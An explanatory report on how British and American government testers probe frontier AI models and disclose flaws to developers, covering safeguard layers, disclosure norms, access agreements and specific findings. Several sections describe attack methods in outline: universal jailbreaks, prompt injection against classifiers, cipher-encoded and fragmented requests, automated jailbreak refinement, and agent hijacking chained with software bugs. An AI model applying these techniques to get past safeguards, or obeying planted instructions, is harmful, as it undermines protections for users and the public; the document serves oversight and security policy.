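# How government testers report flaws in AI models to the companies that make them

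## Who tests AI models, and what there is to disclose

A few governments employ specialists to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections. When the testers find a weakness, they usually tell the developer privately, so that it can fix the problem before a criminal or a hostile state finds it. The practice borrows from software security, where researchers and vendors have spent some thirty years working out how to handle newly found bugs, though that approach only partly fits AI models. The two best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and developers give both access under voluntary agreements.

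### The testers and the developers

Rishi Sunak's government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a turn towards security threats. Its staff test how far a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well it can act without supervision, and how well its protections hold. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its paper *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its testing partners.

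CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It concentrates on demonstrable risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examines foreign systems for backdoors. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release.

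The American body has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page carries the new name, in line with an executive order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency. Nearly everything written about the center's testing uses its older name, CAISI. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) says the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore cannot check what its testers now find.

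### Where a flaw can sit

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. The definition refers to a system because customers use a model with several layers of protection around it, which developers collectively call safeguards. These layers are meant to stop, for example, a user with no training from getting help growing a dangerous pathogen.

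The first layer is the model itself, which may have learned the knowledge needed to answer the request from its training data. A developer can try to remove that knowledge, and if some of it survives, the flaw is in the model. The second layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline or to answer only in part. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a default of giving the general public high-level explanations while withholding the step-by-step detail that a novice would need. A model with a flaw at this layer might decline a plain question but answer it when the user presents it as part of a story.

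Classifiers are smaller AI systems outside the model that scan requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. A classifier can fail on a request phrased unlike anything in its training examples. The next layer is monitoring, in which automated systems and sometimes people look for suspicious patterns across a user's activity. It fails if the user spreads the request over many innocent-looking questions and nobody puts them together. The last layer is enforcement against the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, companies that build products on GPT-5 receive an error and a warning email after repeated high-risk requests, and OpenAI cuts off their access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. A user whose account is banned may open another.

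These layers stop some requests, but people still get through them. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by asking for help planning attacks. It ran into refusals, deleted answers and account suspensions, but still got past the guardrails of all four products, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

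A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one question or one topic. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one does not need to start again for each question. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the difficulty of finding them varies a great deal. For certain categories of request, AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

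The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in agent hijacking, where someone else plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read on the user's behalf. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might open a message containing instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and follow them.

### How software security handles a flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a widely used web server reveals stored passwords in reply to a malformed request. If she publishes immediately, attackers learn of the flaw on the same day as the vendor, but if she tells only the vendor and promises never to publish, the vendor can put off the repair indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. She reports the flaw privately, the vendor confirms it and prepares a fix, and both sides keep quiet for an agreed period, called the embargo. When the fix is released, users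 learn from a public advisory what was wrong and what to install.

When several vendors have the same bug, or the finder and vendor distrust each other, a coordinator acts as an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors, manages the embargo and publishes the advisory. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls the arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Embargoes under the older norms lasted a few months, and the finder could still share the bug privately with other affected parties, so no single vendor could suppress it.

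Standards and legal requirements now support this sequence. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given publicly known bugs a standard identifier, and later additions name the affected products, classify the underlying weakness and score its severity. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends similar duties to software manufacturers (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024). All of these depend on defining a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

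This system had handled very few machine-learning flaws by 2024. Cattell and colleagues cited two CVE entries about machine-learning systems. In another case, a security firm found a way around an AI-based malware detector made by Cylance. CERT/CC issued a note about it, but the finding never received a CVE number.

### What changes when the product is a model

AI models are expected to fail sometimes, and their failures are matters of probability, whereas a software bug is normally either present or absent. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter: a report that one junk message got through is nearly worthless, but a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. The same holds for jailbreaks, where a single screenshot proves little, whether it shows an answer or a refusal. If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance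 of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one attempt and about 87% for a hundred. A developer who tries the reported prompt once will probably see a refusal and may conclude that the report is wrong, while an attacker who keeps trying, by hand or with a script, can expect to get an answer. After a supposed fix, fifty refusals in a row would still occur about 36% of the time if nothing had changed. This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports on a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

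A flaw in an AI model may have no line of code to correct. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has observed that data shape a model's behaviour more than programmers' logic does, so its weaknesses are often hard to pin down yet easy to exploit. To fix a flaw, the developer may retrain the model, add a classifier, or narrow its statement of what the product is for. Most people use commercial models through the developer's servers, where they cannot see which version is running. Once the developer changes something, the person who reported the flaw can no longer reproduce it and has little means of telling whether it was fixed or the model just happened to refuse each attempt.

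One flaw can also affect the models of several companies. Software vendors face a similar problem when many products import the same faulty library, but they can at least look up whether they use it. Rival AI developers may share no code and still have models that are vulnerable to the same technique. Longpre and Appel warn that people who find a flaw often tell only one developer. If the embargo ends when the first company has fixed its model, the advisory may show attackers how to exploit the others.

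The fourth difference, probably the most awkward in practice, is that testers can't call something a flaw without knowing what the system was supposed to do, and developers often leave this vague. Cattell and colleagues use the example of content moderation at Facebook, where models and human reviewers follow the same long rulebook. An outsider can produce an example that looks damning but is only an ordinary error. The company can also dismiss a valid complaint by saying the system is within its normal error rate, which nobody outside can verify. Similar disputes arise over chatbots. Whether a general explanation of how a toxin works counts as a violation depends on the developer's rules, which sometimes don't settle the question.

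### The early debate over adapting the process

Researchers soon disagreed about whether to adapt the software process. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would keep that process and rework the parts that did not fit. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. This definition is narrower than the policy-based one above, and it works only if the developer has stated the model's intent and scope. They therefore asked developers to include them in the model card, the document released with a model, and to widen the scope when unforeseen uses became common. Automated checks would confirm that a reported flaw was reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes so that the developer was not the sole judge of complaints about its own product.

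Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, a position paper with figures as recent as June 2025, took the opposite view and called the adaptation of existing processes "doomed to fail". They listed seven differences between AI security and ordinary cybersecurity:

- companies keep models and data secret, so others cannot inspect or reproduce a flaw;
- the basic weaknesses affect nearly all models and are known already;
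- attacks work query by query, so incidents could arrive in overwhelming numbers;
- defences are immature;
- the cause of a failure is hard to trace;
- one model serves many purposes, and the same error can be trivial in one and dangerous in another;
- the border between an attack on the AI and an ordinary break-in is blurred.

The two camps agree on more than the word "doomed" suggests. Cattell and colleagues also thought the existing process inadequate without substantial changes. Bieringer and colleagues proposed fuller reports, documentation based on model cards and an independent third party to oversee the reporting, all of which have clear precedents in software security. The two groups disagree about whether the old sequence of private report, embargo, fix and publication can still work.

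Immature defences are the most serious threat to that sequence. An embargo gives a company time to repair a flaw, so it serves no purpose if no repair is possible. Bieringer and colleagues therefore left responsible disclosure as an open question and suggested that organisations pool harmful inputs and release them in batches. This objection has since weakened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks on the basis of a few examples. Google disagrees, saying that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for more reporting, so their word alone would not settle the question, but there are also measurements. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the testing non-profit that Gleave leads, attacked four leading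 models under identical conditions and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Since these defences differ so much in strength, they cannot all be hopeless, but they are not complete either. Within days of that result, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were citing a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Fixing a model makes the next attack harder but seldom rules it out. An embargo can still work under those conditions, but someone has to decide how much harder is enough.

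The same evidence partly answers the point about known weaknesses. Given AISI's record, there is little new in finding that a model can be jailbroken somehow, but a developer can learn from and act on a report that a particular technique defeats a particular model with little effort and across many topics.

The problems of secrecy and volume are most serious for the scheme that Bieringer and colleagues had in mind, in which many organisations share incidents with one another. They are much less serious for a government tester who sends a modest number of reports to the one company that holds the model and can rerun the attack itself. Both problems return when anyone wants to warn a second developer or invite reports from the public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, and AISI broadly backed adaptation in a joint post but warned that sorting and managing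 reports could be a heavy burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

The causes of flaws are still hard to trace. This matters less for jailbreaks, because a developer can block an attack without knowing why it works, but it remains a full obstacle for backdoors that someone planted through the training data. The line between attacks on AI and ordinary hacking also remains blurred. Bieringer and colleagues expect AI agents to worsen the problems they list, because a hijacked agent does its damage through email accounts, files and other conventional software. A report about one may therefore belong to two security teams or to neither.

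The objection that has weakened least is that a model can be used for many purposes. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red with green, which hardly matters at a supermarket checkout but could kill someone in a self-driving car. A tester who examines a general-purpose model before release cannot know everywhere customers will deploy it. The NCSC and AISI listed among their unsolved questions how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will run.

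## Agreeing access and terms before testing starts

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to hand over a model, so before testing starts, the two sides negotiate which version the testers will get, how long they can keep it, and who will be told about the flaws they find. Outsiders have seen very little of these agreements, and the US government is fighting a lawsuit that seeks to make its newest terms public.

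### The American terms

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these gave the institute access to models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses had changed. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

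By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never used. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allowed work in classified facilities. CAISI's announcement addresses flaws only by referring to information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". It mentions no deadline for reporting a flaw to the developer and no requirement that the developer fix it.

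President Trump opened a separate channel on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

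The 30 days therefore end when the chosen partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House withdrew that draft on May 21, after Trump reportedly objected that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

The order is fairly specific about protecting developers, with access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It is much vaguer about what developers get back. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and an agency that finds a weakness in a model's safeguards has no duty under the order to tell the company. The benchmark also measures how well a model can hack, not whether its safeguards hold, so a model could score very high without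 having a flaw in the sense of a broken policy.

The details were left to the framework, which the White House has not published. A White House official announced on August 3 that the tests were final, but gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Technology companies went to Washington the next day to review the text. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies eligible to take part would learn what was in it, and the AI Now Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right later called for the framework to be published, in a letter reported by Semafor.

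Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. This was despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

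Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, one day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The framework was not final until five weeks after that message, so officials were evidently approving early users before they had finished writing the rules.

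The government says it cannot release any part of the seven pages because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for some of the material. A company that knew the exact threshold on the hacking benchmark could tune a model to score just below it, and the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists. It is harder to see the danger in publishing a procedure that covers whom the testers notify, within how many days, and what happens next. CERT/CC has followed public rules of that kind for decades, and those rules don't reveal the bugs it handles.

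### The British terms

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) arrangements are also voluntary, and neither it nor the companies appear to have published the text of an agreement. AISI's own account, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long. It describes the work as a way to inform governments about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems, and says that the companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' websites for more detail.

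Britain therefore has no equivalent of the American order, which sets a threshold and a 30-day limit and lists the agencies in charge. This gives AISI more freedom to shape each project with the developer. It also makes it harder for Parliament and the public to hold either side to account, since even the main terms are unknown.

### What testers get to see

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described the access they had given government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes, among other things, UK AISI's attempts to get past the company's protections against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both governments' attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks. Ordinary users don't get any of this access. Each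 kind helps testers find flaws faster but also makes the test less like a real attack.

Both companies let the testers attack prototypes of safeguards before launch. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. Changes are easiest at this stage, because no customer relies on the system yet. But the prototype may change before launch, so a flaw in it may disappear for unrelated reasons, and the last round of changes may introduce a new one that no tester sees.

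Helpful-only models, which have had their refusals removed, show what a model can do. A tester who gets a vague answer from a protected model needs one for comparison, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the safeguards are still working or the model lacks the knowledge to give a better answer. Comparing the two answers also lets her judge how well the jailbreak worked. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against one defence after another, whereas an outside attacker faces all the defences at once. An alarming answer from a helpful-only model is evidence of what the safeguards need to block, but not of whether they fail to block it.

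Anthropic also showed testers its classifier scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks every request it scores above 50 out of 100. An ordinary user learns only that a request failed, but a tester who sees the score drop from 95 to 70 after a rewording knows that the change helped, even though both versions were blocked. She can find a weakness in an afternoon that might take an outsider weeks of guessing, so her time is a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

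OpenAI similarly let AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models, meaning the written steps by which they reached a verdict. Attackers don't see this reasoning, and they usually don't see the verdict either. If a monitor lets a dangerous exchange through, its reasoning may suggest whether it failed to recognise the subject or recognised it and judged it permissible. The first mistake calls for better training and the second for clearer instructions.

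**Policy documents** show testers what the developer meant to forbid, which outside researchers often cannot establish. Both companies shared their internal rules. Anthropic also shared specific prohibited requests, the criteria for judging answers, the design of its safeguards and a record of known vulnerabilities. This helped testers decide where to look, whereas an attacker has to guess at most of it. The documents may also narrow the search too far, because a tester who works from a company's own list of dangers is less likely to notice one that the company left out. According to OpenAI's account, AISI tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies".

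Finally, OpenAI **switched off enforcement** against the testers' accounts and selectively disabled other protections so that AISI could examine single components. Otherwise the testers would have lost their accounts long before they reached the inner layers of protection. Switching off enforcement probably did more than any other arrangement to make the test unrealistic. If perfecting an attack takes 400 flagged requests and the company bans an account after 20, an outsider would have to go through 20 accounts. OpenAI reports that by the end of the intensive phase AISI could find universal attacks only with sophisticated techniques and many flagged requests, and that a real attacker would probably have been banned along the way.

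OpenAI is right that some of these failures would be much harder for a malicious user to find. But a developer could take this argument too far by dismissing any finding that relied on special access. A jailbreak that a tester could discover only with classifier scores may still work for someone who has never seen them, if the method leaks or a patient group happens to find it. Attackers as a group also aren't limited to a small team and a few weeks, as government testers are.

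Testers can use their special access to find a flaw, then repeat the attack from an ordinary account on the released product, with every protection running. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, came close to this. The testers used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version, so the flaws they found were in a product that customers were using. A negotiator who wants thorough and realistic results should ask for enough time to do both kinds of testing.

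### The terms to settle

Time is short if all the testing has to happen before release, when a fix protects the most people but the company is also most anxious to launch. AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It lasted roughly three times as long as the 30 days of access that the executive order allows, though the order provides for a benchmark of hacking ability, which takes less time than repeated rounds of attack and repair. Accepting 30 days as the norm for every kind of test would rule out the sort of work that OpenAI itself praises. Testing after release offers a stable target and real conditions, but attackers are looking for flaws at the same time. The 2024 agreements sensibly allowed testing both before and after release.

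Both companies prefer continuing work to a single test. OpenAI and AISI met about once a week, and Anthropic had daily contact with the testers at critical times. Anthropic argues that outsiders need time to learn a system before they can find its more complex weaknesses, while a public bug bounty is better at finding many varied ones. A long relationship also has drawbacks. It takes up the time of specialists, and CAISI has few to spare. Testers who have helped a company improve its safeguards for months are also partly judging their own work when they assess the result. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened", which may well be true, but AISI helped strengthen them. One way to reduce this problem is to have different people carry out the final test.

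The parties then have to decide who sees the results. A report on a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for repeating it, so a developer will want few people to read it. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from across government to take part, which brings in people who know about weapons or intelligence but also increases the number of people who see the results. If the details of a flaw are classified, the engineer who has to fix it may not have the clearance to read them. An agreement can address this in advance by requiring an unclassified version for the developer, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The order's phrase "as appropriate" leaves that decision to the agencies.

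A related worry is who checks the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to rule on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside would catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. It concedes that another layer of review takes time and resources.

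The companies have had more control than the government testers over what gets published. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public what the testers had found, and they chose the examples. Their posts are informative and franker than they needed to be, but a company is unlikely to write up a finding it declined to fix. CAISI has meanwhile stopped publishing its research. Better publication terms would let the testers publish their own account after an embargo and let the developer remove only details that would help an attacker.

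The public documents give the least detail on what happens if the two sides disagree, for example if a tester thinks a flaw should delay a launch and the developer thinks it trivial. Neither the 2025 accounts nor CAISI's announcement describes a procedure for this, and the executive order specifically creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The seven secret pages may contain a procedure. If they do not, a tester whose report the developer rejects can only keep arguing or take the matter to someone with power over the company.

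### How well voluntary access has worked

The main argument for voluntary access is that companies give testers more help than a law could easily require. A law could make a company hand over a model by a certain date, but it would be hard to compel its engineers to build custom test versions, explain their designs every week and point out where they suspect weaknesses. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test the models that matter most. The 2025 accounts support him, since the companies shared information they would normally guard closely and changed their products in response. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from the participants, and from two companies that were willing to discuss it. It shows how well the arrangement can work with a cooperative developer, but it is little guide to how it would work with an uncooperative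 one.

Critics say that access that depends on goodwill can shrink at any time, and AISI's access did shrink in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites Politico. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as part of Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

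The damage was limited. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Washington had reversed its request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Still, the episode showed that an agreement between AISI and an American developer depends on Washington's consent. The usual criticism, that a developer may not want to be tested, misses this weakness. Here the pressure came from another government, and AISI's good relations with the companies did not protect against it.

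Some critics in the United States have the opposite complaint, that companies can no longer refuse. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing the model widely. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI objected to making such government vetting permanent. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether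 it restricts sharing with foreign governments.

This complaint comes from more than one political side. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official on the president's AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Just Security counters that the order invokes no statutory power, so courts would quickly stop any attempt to turn it into a permit system. That is a good legal argument, but it helps only a company prepared to sue, and most companies with a launch waiting and rivals close behind would rather accept a two-week delay.

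Conner is therefore right about the pressure, although "licensing" makes the system sound somewhat better than it is. A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, but here it may be unable to do either. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to pass a law that properly establishes the power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

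A developer may begin to treat the tester as part of the licensing authority. If it expects a bad report to delay its launch, it has good reason to offer only the minimum, which is a finished model for 30 days, with no internal documents and no candid conversations with engineers. The pressure that guarantees the government some access could therefore deprive it of the deep access that let testers find the flaws in 2025. The government could guard against this by separating the people who look for flaws from those who decide on release, but it seems to be moving the other way. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

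## What government testers found that developers had missed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one of the flaws that deep access uncovered in 2025. It began as a pair of bugs in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI's testers judged harmless. This is the most convincing public example of a government team finding something serious that a developer had overlooked. Most other cases are harder to judge because companies seldom publish what they already knew.

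### Two bugs in ChatGPT Agent

Users of ChatGPT Agent can log in to websites so that it can act for them there, for instance to book a trip. During that session, the agent controls a computer system and can use whatever the user has logged in to. CAISI's team attacked the released version in July 2025 and found two traditional vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in ordinary software rather than in the model. Because of the product's other security measures, the testers first concluded that an attacker could not exploit either one.

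After further analysis, the testers combined the two bugs with agent hijacking and built a working demonstration that also got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections. The attack succeeded about half the time. Under circumstances that OpenAI does not specify, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

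An attack that works 50 per cent of the time is still dangerous, because someone who plants instructions where many agents will read them doesn't need every attempt to succeed. A competent team from either security or AI alone could easily have missed the danger. Conventional security reviewers might have found the bugs but given them low priority because other defences blocked them. Specialists in attacking models might have hijacked the agent without knowing about the bugs that made hijacking so damaging. CAISI put people from both fields on one team, and OpenAI credits that mix for the result. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

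OpenAI calls the vulnerabilities novel. It mentions its own internal security testing of the product but doesn't give the results, and it doesn't say how many hours CAISI spent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. It very probably hadn't known about them before, since a company would be unlikely to leave a known way to take over its customers' accounts in a live product when it could fix it that quickly.

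### Biological safeguards and classifiers in 2025

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced many more findings. Between May and August 2025, a team of jailbreak specialists and biosecurity experts looked for universal jailbreaks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports.

Some of these reports described universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring systems. AISI's testers found these jailbreaks partly by hand and partly with automated attacks. Other reports described more mundane flaws in how OpenAI had configured parts of its products, which let harmful content in or out without triggering any moderation. A better classifier would not have helped, because it would not have been applied to the text. Engineers who check each component separately can easily miss such a gap, since every component works on its own. OpenAI found the end-to-end part of AISI's testing "especially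 beneficial", which suggests that OpenAI's other tests had covered such gaps less well.

OpenAI reports that the other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Those campaigns may also have found some of the dozen flaws that AISI reported. OpenAI does not list what the campaigns found, say whether they ran before AISI's work or alongside it, or give a figure for AISI's own hours, so its account does not show that AISI found a dozen flaws that the campaigns had missed.

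Anthropic gave both governments' testers several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and later ones too, and the testers found weaknesses before and after the classifiers went into use with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some attacks used prompt injection, hiding instructions that led the classifier to let an exchange through. Others disguised harmful text with ciphers or similar encodings, or broke it into pieces that looked harmless separately. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built automated systems that improve a weak jailbreak step by step, and one produced an effective universal jailbreak.

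Anthropic does not say which government found which weakness, how long each took to find, how often the attacks worked, or what its own staff had found in the same versions. The redesign is better evidence of a missed problem than the length of the list is. Companies patch individual jailbreaks all the time, but are unlikely to rebuild a defence over a problem they had already understood and accepted.

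### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026 the government findings were appearing in system cards, the documents that developers publish when they release a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI tested the model's safeguards against cyberattacks before its launch in April. OpenAI gave AISI a version representative of the one it was about to release, another that refused fewer cyber requests, and a set of malicious requests. With six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that made the model produce forbidden content in response to every malicious request in the set. The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

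OpenAI had hired other outside experts to attack the same safeguards, and it reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from their campaigns. Because OpenAI had been adjusting the safeguards during those campaigns, it was largely checking its repairs against the attacks that had prompted them. The result is little evidence that the safeguards would block new attacks, and AISI had just produced a new one in less than a working day. OpenAI changed the safeguards again after AISI's report, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

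The card does not give the hours or the number of successful attacks for the other campaigns. AISI's result is remarkable if those experts spent hundreds of hours without finding a jailbreak as broad, but less so if they found several.

For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI relied more heavily on automation, using more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. That is about a month of work for a thousand such chips. Experts and outside testers also attacked the models, and OpenAI describes the testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. Even so, somebody soon found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited. An automated search can try a huge number of variations on the methods its designers gave it, but the designers may not have thought of the method that works.

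### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with new classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the developer's own testing in more detail than the earlier accounts do, so it is the best place to compare what different testers found.

Anthropic ran a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Fable 5, with safeguards added that were similar to Fable 5's. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on a specific, simpler task. A separate private bounty used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

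Based on these figures, the public attempts also averaged about 36 seconds each, so most can't have involved much thought. Anthropic lists several reasons for caution, including that participants could not automate their attacks through the model's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block to try a different next step, both of which a serious attacker would want to do.

Anthropic did some similar testing with its own automated attacker, which could rewind and had up to 400 turns to get the target to complete a short cyber task. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic also hired outside firms, most of which tested the Opus 4.8 variant. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs found a way to make the model exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, but took five days to adapt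 the method to the launch version of the safeguards. The firm then spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak. It found none, but got answers to some single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks.

Within a few hours of receiving the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later they had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet reliably get the model to complete a long task, and they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

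AISI and Anthropic did not jointly apply a definition of a universal jailbreak, so it is unclear whether this was one. Anthropic defines it as a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. It says that neither the public bounty nor Trajectory Labs found one, but it does not say whether AISI's attack qualifies. AISI's statement, which Anthropic printed in the card, does not use the word "universal". AISI wrote that the jailbreak worked on single questions "in domains like vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and it called its results interim.

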